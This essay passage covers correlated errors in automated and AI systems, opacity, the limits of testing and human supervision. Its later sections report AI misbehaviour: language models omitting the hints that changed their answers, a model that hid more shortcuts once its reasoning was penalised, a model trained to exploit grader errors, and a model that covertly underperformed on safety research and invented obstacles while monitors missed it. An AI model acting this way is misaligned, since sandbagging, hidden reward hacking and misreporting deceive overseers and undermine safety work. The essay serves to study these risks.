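In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this situation, which they called *algorithmic monoculture*. They proved that firms can make worse choices overall by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than each firm's own judgement. For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, choosing in random order. One applicant is excellent and the other two are ordinary.

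| Who ranks the applicants | Excellent applicant comes first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiters | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| The algorithm | 64% | 23% | 13% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the excellent applicant whenever it ranks her last, so one of them hires her 87% of the time. That rises to 89% if each firm relies on its own recruiters, because the second firm often corrects the first firm's mistake.

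Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. Adopting it raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 44.5% to 47.1% if its rival uses recruiters, and from about 43% to 43.5% if its rival uses the algorithm. So both firms adopt it, and each has a 43.5% chance of hiring her instead of the 44.5% it would have had if neither had adopted it. The loss is small and disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, two firms sharing an algorithm would do better than two firms using recruiters if the algorithm ranked her last less than 11% of the time.

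Using different products helps only if they make different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

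*HumanSightBench* (2026), a newer test of how well models understand images, found that eight models all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs. The models may have given different wrong answers, and some questions are harder than others. But if each model failed half the questions independently, all eight would fail only about 11 of the same questions, even in a single run.

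Taking a vote among several models may add less than it seems to, because their errors can be correlated. The variance formula implies that *n* equally reliable models whose errors have a correlation of *r* reduce random error about as much as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. Eight models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it about as much as 1.8 independent ones.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

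A shared weakness is especially dangerous in a task that a system seems to have mastered, because people have stopped checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models for this kind of weakness, often called *brittleness*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

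Much of a drop like this can come from small error rates compounding. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. If it answers 100 such questions a day, only about one day in 20 will be free of mistakes. That daily figure is more useful than the 97% to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd. The models are also improving quickly, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

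The best models' failures were mostly intermittent, since they got at least one answer right in every group of related questions. A test can easily miss an intermittent error, but copies of the model are unlikely to all make it at once, and asking again may correct it. Errors of perception, which made up 73% of the wrong answers, are harder to correct. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with them than with errors on text.

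*TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve puzzles in three-dimensional scenes on a screen and found that misjudging depth was the leading cause of failure for every model. The models also misread pictures of the results of their own actions, so a second look often did not help. Robotaxis use different sensors and software, so these error rates do not apply to them directly. But they have trouble with unfamiliar situations, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep meeting new ones as the company expands.

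### Chain reactions

Errors can also spread between machines that share no software, when one machine's output is another's input. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, according to US regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

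If each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades, the program then sells another 0.09 × *k* contracts. With five trades per contract, it sells 0.45 more, then 0.2, and the reaction dies out. With 12 trades, it sells 1.08 more, and each round is bigger than the last. The exchange disputed how much of the crash was due to the fund, but a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in futures prices. Each program did roughly what its owner wanted, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

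Errors may also spread within a single AI agent. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then misread the results of that edit too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of agents and found that knowing when earlier errors happened improved predictions of later ones. The analysis, which Yan and colleagues call exploratory, does not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task can produce several errors independently. If each error does lead to *n* more on average, and *n* is below 1, one original error results in an average of 1 / (1 − *n*) errors, including itself. That is two errors when *n* is 0.5 and ten when *n* is 0.9.

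When automated systems act quickly, people have little time to stop an error from spreading, which is why Scharre used the runaway trading software at Knight Capital as a warning about weapons. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm had put new code on seven of its eight servers, and that a reused setting activated old, disused code on the eighth. While trying to stop the flood of orders, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old code then ran on all eight.

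Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to argue that companies spend too much on preventing failures and too little on limiting what a failure can do:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure does harm × average harm

The figures for Knight Capital rest on assumed probabilities, but the general point doesn't depend on them. The firm lost about $10 million a minute, so a switch that stopped trading after five minutes might have kept the loss to about $50 million, even with the same faulty code.

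### Attackers

The calculations so far assume that faults arise by chance, but an attacker can trigger one on purpose and time it to do the most harm. A single weakness exposes every machine if they all run the same software, but only about a tenth of them if they run ten unrelated kinds. Using different software gives less protection than this in practice. Researchers have found that an image designed to fool one recognition program often fools others trained separately.

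Attackers can also spread malicious code through the maker's own updates. In 2020 hackers hid such code in an update to SolarWinds's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Swindlers deceive people too, but they usually have to persuade each victim separately.

### Faults that people share

People share faults too, as the Patriot crews did, and drunk driving rises on holidays. Some shared human errors have been much deadlier than any robotaxi stoppage. For decades, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden death. These experts worked independently but had learned from the same books. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

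Programmers who work separately still make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification, working independently. The programs were very reliable, but in more than 1,200 of a million tests, two or more of them failed the same test, far more often than if their faults had been independent.

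A fair comparison would look at how strongly human errors are correlated with each other and how strongly machine errors are, but nobody has measured either well. Even a tiny correlation matters in a large population: with a million drivers, a correlation of 0.0001 multiplies the variance of the daily number of crashes by about 100. But a holiday only makes crashes more likely for many drivers, and most of them still get home safely. A software fault can stop every car that meets the same condition, as happened to the Baidu cars in Wuhan. People's shared errors also tend to build up over years, which gives others more time to notice them, though noticing the one about babies' sleeping positions took about two decades.

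### Repairs that reach every car

Shared software also makes repairs quicker, because a problem with one car can lead to a change in how every car in the fleet drives. Waymo temporarily suspended services and recalled its software in 2026 after one of its cars ran into trouble on a flooded road in San Antonio, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A person who gets through a flood may avoid the next one, but other drivers learn nothing from it. When a carmaker recalls an ordinary car for a mechanical fault, the owner has to take it to a garage, and many never do.

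A software update may not fix the problem. Waymos kept passing school buses after an update and kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall, and during the November storm one blocked a flooded junction. A faulty update also spreads as fast as a good one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

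A company can guard against this by trying an update on a few cars first, but the other cars then keep the old fault for longer. If the old fault injures one person a day and the trial lasts a week, the delay allows about seven injuries. If a bad update would injure 500 people before anyone could withdraw it, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of a bad update is above 1.4%. This assumes that a week on a few cars is enough to reveal the problem.

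## What opacity adds to the risk

A company has to try an update on real roads because its engineers can't work out in advance everything the new software will do. Any large program has this problem to some degree, but it is worse for one that learns from examples, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Nobody can directly observe how a driver or a judge reaches a decision either, and some philosophers think it is unfair to require more transparency from machines.

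### Kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three reasons why people can't tell how a program reached a decision. Its owner may keep it secret, as the company behind COMPAS did with its formula. The people it affects may lack the expertise to read it. Or it may be a learned model so complex that even its builders can't follow it. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an expert can read the code for those who can't. Neither remedy helps much with complexity, because an expert given the billions of numbers in a large neural network couldn't tell from them what the network will do next.

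Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things one can know about a system. The first is the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn an input into an output. The second is how the code carries out that algorithm. The third is what happened on a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Patriot's method of tracking missiles was sound in principle, but a fault in how the code stored the time let a Scud through in 1991. Knight Capital's engineers could read their code, but did not know that one of their eight servers was running an old version.

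Handwritten programs can be opaque too. Creel gives the example of climate models, which join many smaller models with "kludges", patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory. After enough patches, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program follows.

Engineers know how a learned model was trained but often can't state the procedure it learned. This makes faults harder to recognise. Specialists who examined Patriot's clock could see that it was wrong because they knew what a clock should do. Nobody can tell that part of a neural network is doing its job badly without knowing what that job is.

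### The double-standard argument

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that no judge or loan officer could meet that standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument before attacking it:

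1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the demand is a mistake, but they still think people should have a right to an everyday explanation. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we explain it by saying she is saving for a house, not by describing her brain cells. Similarly, an insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that stricter rules for machines would probably be right if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

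### How well people explain themselves

The first premise depends on psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by settling on a plausible cause, so they are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

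Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Since the stockings were identical, there was also no good reason to prefer one pair. A judge who says she set bail because the defendant had missed three court dates is citing a noticeable and plausible cause, so by Nisbett and Wilson's theory she may well be right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

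In later experiments, researchers caught individuals giving false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in no more than 26% by any measure. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

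People may stay silent about a swap partly out of politeness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two similar experiments with 64 people while measuring their pupils. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person mentioned it, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own minds better than the earlier experiment suggested. But this doesn't make their explanations more reliable, because an invented reason misleads anyone who relies on it, whether or not the person who gave it knew it was false.

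People also overrate how well they understand experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood how an expert or an algorithm would judge a defendant, a medical scan or a job interview. People claimed to understand the expert better. When they first had to try explaining the process, their confidence fell for both, but further for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. This shows that feeling we understand judges and doctors is poor evidence that we do, but not that they are as hard to understand as the algorithms.

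The first premise is therefore roughly right if transparency means giving a true account of what caused a decision. But people also want explanations to help them predict the next decision, and engineers want them to help repair faults.

### Reasons as promises

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that the reasons people give for their decisions help to predict what they will do, even when those reasons were at first made up. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to that standard. Her colleagues will complain if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she has a motive to act consistently with her explanation from then on.

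Some choice-blindness experiments support this. Participants who defended the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, false feedback about people's political opinions changed those opinions for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for them. But the effect isn't universal. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, changed people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when later asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of the trials.

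Peters contrasts the manager with a program such as LIME, which explains another program's decisions from outside. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple approximation to the results. If a bail program relies on ethnicity, and ethnicity is correlated with age in the data, an explainer may report that the bail program relies on age. The explanation stays wrong because it doesn't change how the bail program works. If a judge says she relied on age, however, an appeal court can hold her to it.

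Peters concedes that nobody had tested whether human or machine explanations better predict later decisions. Chatbots also complicate the contrast, because the same model produces both the decision and the explanation, and its earlier text in a conversation can affect what it writes next. But unless the developer stores the explanation, it won't affect the model's decision about the next applicant.

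### Explanations for repair

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think we should ask more of machines than of people because we can inspect and redesign machines. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people, after software pushed its nose down. An engineer needs to know that the software was relying on a single faulty sensor, not just that it "believed" the nose was too high. We can demand this sort of explanation from a manufacturer but not from a pilot, because nobody understands the brain well enough to explain a pilot's decisions that way.

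The example also shows a limit of transparency, because being able to find a fault doesn't mean that anyone will fix it in time. Boeing's engineers could read this software, but a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, killing 157 people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other example is a network that recognises dogs in pictures. One of the quantities it calculates along the way might be

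x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary word describes this quantity, and if an explainer translates it as "floppy ears", nobody can easily check the translation. An everyday explanation of such a network may simply not exist, which weakens the suggestion that machines can always offer what people offer.

### Different minds behind the same silence

Hill disputes only the second premise. Hill argues that we can tolerate not knowing how a judge's mind works because human minds are "stable, uniform, and safe" compared with AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings, and we have observed them for a long time, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do, however mysterious the official's reasoning.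 A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

Hill's argument requires only that human minds be relatively safe. Calling them "safe" outright is generous, because some people become torturers or corrupt judges, and minds that are alike can share prejudices. But police, courts and employers know roughly what people do wrong and have built their safeguards around it.

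Hill accepts that this difference would disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and had proved predictable over a long time. The argument is therefore weak against a fixed program that clinics have used for years to read eye photographs. It is much stronger against a model that its developer replaces every few months, or one that an army uses in a kind of war where the model has not been used before.

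### What changes in the risk

Opacity does not necessarily make a system fail more often. Suppose a court can choose between a points formula printed on a card and a neural network that gives the same answer for every defendant. Both make the same mistakes, but officials can read the card before using it in another state and ask whether each item still makes sense there.

A system that performs well in one place can perform worse in another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two, but 0.82 at a third. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one of the original systems (34% against 1%), and networks could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. The network had apparently used signs of the hospital to help predict pneumonia. Anyone who knew this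 could have predicted that it would do worse at the third hospital, but without that knowledge, an estimate of its accuracy there should have been a wide range.

Opacity can also hide a fault until it hurts someone. In the 1990s American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This was true in the hospitals' records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home. The most accurate program was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. As Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015, it might have learned the same rule, or others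 that nobody had noticed. More testing on the same records would not have helped, because the asthma rule was correct for the patients in them.

Repairs are also harder to check. A programmer who finds the line of code that causes an error can correct it and see why the error won't return. Engineers who retrain a network may have only tests to rely on. If the fault appeared in one case in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the next 1,000 cases will be free of it even if the retraining achieved nothing. The engineers need about 30,000 clean cases to be 95% confident that the fault has become rarer. They also need to check that the retraining hasn't made the network worse at something else.

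### How little testing can prove

Some systems would need more testing than anyone could do. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed that nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. By the same arithmetic that makes Waymo's death rate hard to measure, it would take three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand running at once. If a test reveals a fault, the engineers have to correct it and restart the count, because the earlier hours tested a different program.

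Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of running several independently written programs and letting them vote. The shortcut depends on the programs failing independently, so that if each failed once in 100,000 hours, all of them would almost never fail together. Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that separate programs don't fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

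Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. If we start with no idea of the failure rate and a program then runs for *t* hours without failing, then

chance of no failure in the next *x* hours = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is 99%. The chance is only 50% for another 1,000 hours and 0.1% for another million. To be confident over longer periods, we need other evidence, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or long experience with something very similar.

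An examiner giving a practical driving test in Britain already knows that the learner sees, tires and fears injury much as other people do, and that millions of earlier learners passed a similar test and mostly drove safely afterwards. This knowledge provides most of the evidence that a learner who passes will drive safely, and the test, which lasts about 40 minutes, adds a little. If the test were all we knew about the learner, the formula would give her only a 50% chance of driving for another 40 minutes without a serious error.

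This background knowledge covers only tasks that many people have already done. It was no help in predicting how the crew of Air France 447 would react when they lost their airspeed readings. People can also build up such knowledge about machines, if each version resembles the last. But if engineers can't tell what changed inside a model between versions, they will find it hard to judge how much of the earlier versions' record still applies.

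Mathematical proof can occasionally replace the missing years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined small neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Without needing to understand how the networks worked, they proved that some would never give certain kinds of bad advice for any input within a stated range, and found inputs for which others broke the rules. However, each network had only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, and the rules concerned quantities such as distance and speed, which are much easier to write as a formula than "never attack a civilian".

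Opacity matters little where errors are common and soon become visible. A court can discover within a few hundred cases that a bail score is wrong a third of the time, even if no one understands how the score works. Opacity is most dangerous in systems that must almost never fail, because neither testing nor inspection can then show that failures are rare enough.

### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine is right to put tested accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. Relying on a convincing explanation can also kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial whose first results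 came out in 1989, 7.7% of patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that many important decisions don't require a choice between an accurate model and one people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, we could use it instead. If it matches for only 90% of defendants, the other 10% get a wrong explanation and can't tell that it's wrong. Rudin would rather use a readable model from the start. She gives a short set of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

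Rudin is persuasive about bail. In Dressel and Farid's study, a formula using two facts about each defendant did as well as COMPAS, so a court loses almost nothing by choosing the readable formula. London is more persuasive about breast screening, because no short list of rules reads a mammogram as well as a neural network. The Swedish trial also tested the whole screening process on the kind of women it was meant for, which gives patients there better evidence that it works than an explanation could.

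But London's position depends on having such a trial. Evidence about aspirin accumulates because the drug stays the same, while a company may change a model before its trial is over. The asthma rule also shows that accuracy on old records isn't the tested accuracy London has in mind. A randomised trial would probably have exposed the rule, but only after some patients had been wrongly sent home.

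### What a model's own explanation is worth

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but they remain partly opaque because this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. As in the stockings experiment, the models usually gave a respectable reason and left out the hint that had changed their answer.

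Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement. An employer who punished staff for admitting mistakes in emails would get a similar result. Google gives the training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

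Researchers can check a machine's account against its workings in a way that psychologists can't with people. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could test their explanation by switching features off and seeing whether the answer changed. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it left much out.

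Such methods can still find faults that nobody has seen in use. Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The teams knew there was something to find, which made their task easier than checking a new model that may have no hidden goal.

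These results weaken the double-standard argument. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could become more transparent than people. If machines can, it is reasonable to ask for more transparency from them, just as we ask airliners but not pilots to carry flight recorders.

### Errors that follow a disposition

Most risk calculations assume that a system's errors don't depend on the work's purpose. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported an exception. It gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version, and did not disclose that its safety work was worse. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and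 invent obstacles. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. It said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The model's average score would also have hidden its poor performance on safety research. If one task in 20 is safety research, the overall score is 15.7% instead of 16%, a difference small enough to look like chance. All the harm would be to the work meant to make such models safer. An ordinary incompetent model would do badly at both kinds of task, so testers would find the weakness by testing either one.

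Employers have always faced a similar problem, because misconduct by staff is also hard to detect. A clerk who steals makes deliberate errors in the accounts rather than random ones, and an official who disapproves of a policy may carry it out slowly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 frauds by employees for its 2024 report and found that the typical fraud went undetected for a year. About 87% of the culprits had never faced a fraud charge, so a criminal record check would have cleared them.

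But employers know what thieves want, so they lock up the cash and require a second person to sign large payments. In the same report, 43% of the frauds came to light through a tip, most often from another employee. Second signatures and tips both rely on a colleague who is likely to be honest even if the clerk isn't. If the clerk and the colleague are copies of one model, they may share the same disposition and might not report each other. A company that doesn't know how its model acquired a disposition also has trouble guessing which tasks to watch.

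Repeated comparisons are much easier to run on a machine than on a person. OpenAI could repeatedly give its model the same task under two descriptions and compare the results, while a clerk would remember the first version and soon become suspicious. But someone has to think of the right comparison first, and OpenAI had a reason to make this one only because its staff had already noticed the model abandoning work.

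## Whether human supervision lowers the risk

When nobody can show that a machine is safe enough to work alone, the usual remedy is human supervision. OpenAI discovered that its model had done poor safety work only because people had been watching what it did. Supervision helps only if the supervisor notices errors in time, knows what to do about them and doesn't overturn too many of the machine's correct decisions.

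### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why human supervision is hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate industrial plants because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, which is harder than running the plant by hand.

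Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. A fault is also likely to require more skill than normal operation. Someone running a plant by hand knows what it has been doing for the past hour, and operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for a shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over lacks that knowledge. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

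Bainbridge thought the most basic problem with human supervision was logical. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong.

Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" seems too strong, since airline pilots supervise autopilots for hours and crashes are very rare. But airlines do much of what Bainbridge recommended, such as fitting alarms and making pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and pilots usually have minutes to deal with a fault. Bainbridge also noted that people who supervise the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Drivers supervising automated cars get almost no such training, and may have only seconds to respond.

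### The last six seconds before the Uber crash

Macrae's account of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg focused on the software, which left emergencies to a safety driver, an employee at the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software and the driver were doing.

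| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, with Herzberg now in plain view ahead | Still looking down |
| 2 | Reaches the last point at which full braking would avoid the crash | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for a second | Still looking down |
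| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The alarm came far too late to help. To prevent the crash, the safety driver would have had to brake almost a second before the software detected the emergency, so Uber was relying on her to notice danger sooner than the system she was supervising.

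Uber's safety driver was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Boredom during the trip can't be the whole explanation, because she had set up the phone before the drive. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so its safety drivers had good reason to expect an uneventful trip.

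Uber had made her job harder five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one, who also had to record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed the safety driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera system that alerted the safety driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

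### Drivers who watch cars, and cars that watch drivers

Many ordinary cars now have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. If it made driving safer, insurance claims should fall. IIHS (2024), with its sister institute, compared claims for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Those with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking led to 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction, and the results for BMWs were similar.

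Police records don't clearly show that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than unequipped ones, and Rogues that also had partial automation did so 62% less often. But the advantage of the cars with partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little. It was also greatest in the dark, and these cars were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain some of the difference.

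Partial automation could still prevent some crashes despite these results. The researchers couldn't tell whether drivers had switched it on. If drivers used it for a fifth of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 4%, which is hard to detect. The cars were also between five and eleven years old.

The evidence is much stronger for the reverse arrangement, in which a person drives and the machine monitors. Automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with only the basic braking system had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those with the fullest set of aids had 39% fewer, though the fuller sets also included newer versions of each aid. Emergency braking gives the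 machine the task Bainbridge thought people do worst, which is monitoring for rare events.

Cars can also monitor the supervising driver, though not yet very well. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 in which Fords steering themselves hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. A camera tracked each driver's eyes, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, and it couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. In both cases, the driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary car in time. One of the two Ford drivers was impaired and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, which would have been dangerous in any car.

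### What a reviewer adds

The effect of supervision is easiest to calculate when a person reviews separate decisions, such as those on scans or benefit claims. If a system gets ten cases in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer catches half of these errors, five remain. But if the reviewer has grown used to the system being right and catches only a tenth, nine remain.

Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. Altogether,

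errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. For 10,000 cases:

| System's errors | Share caught | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | none | 50 |
| 100 | 10% | none | 90 |
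| 100 | 50% | 0.2% | 70 |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 590 |

The reviewers in the last two rows are equally good. They remove 41% of the weaker system's errors but increase the stronger system's errors by about half, because the stronger system makes many more correct decisions for every error, and reviewers can wrongly change those decisions. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who catches half its errors will add more errors than she removes if she wrongly changes more than about one correct decision in 200. If the system improves to one error in 1,000, that limit falls to about one in 2,000.

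This counts all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing a tumour is ten times as harmful as recalling a healthy patient, and the system's errors are all missed tumours, the reviewer in the fourth row prevents 50 missed tumours and adds 99 recalls of healthy patients, which greatly reduces the total harm. So whoever decides on supervision has to know which kind of error the supervisor should prevent.

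### Experiments with people and AI

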